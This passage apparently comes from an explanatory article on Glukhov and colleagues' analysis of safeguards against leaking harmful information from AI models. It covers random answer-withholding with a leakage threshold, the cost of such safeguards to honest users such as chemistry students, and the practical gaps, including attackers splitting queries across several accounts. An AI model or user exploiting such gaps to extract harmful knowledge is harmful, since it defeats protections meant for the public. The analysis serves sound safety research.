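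One safeguard that achieves this simply withholds answers at random. It gives the real answer with probability

t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from any single answer),

or always, if that ratio is above 1, and otherwise returns nothing. If the most revealing answer leaks 0.5, then t is 0.01, and users get a real answer once in a hundred requests. An honest user loses 99% of the benefit wherever the company applies the rule.

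Glukhov and colleagues prove that even with more sophisticated safeguards, an honest user can learn at most ε plus an amount that depends partly on how far their question is from any harmful one. Someone asking about medieval history might lose almost no information, while a chemistry student could lose a great deal because an attacker could use the same facts the student needs.

The guarantee also needs information that no company has. A company would have to list the harmful questions, describe what attackers might already believe, and calculate the most revealing answer the model could give to any prompt. It would then have to enforce the limit of k answers, which is difficult when one person can open several accounts or share answers with friends.
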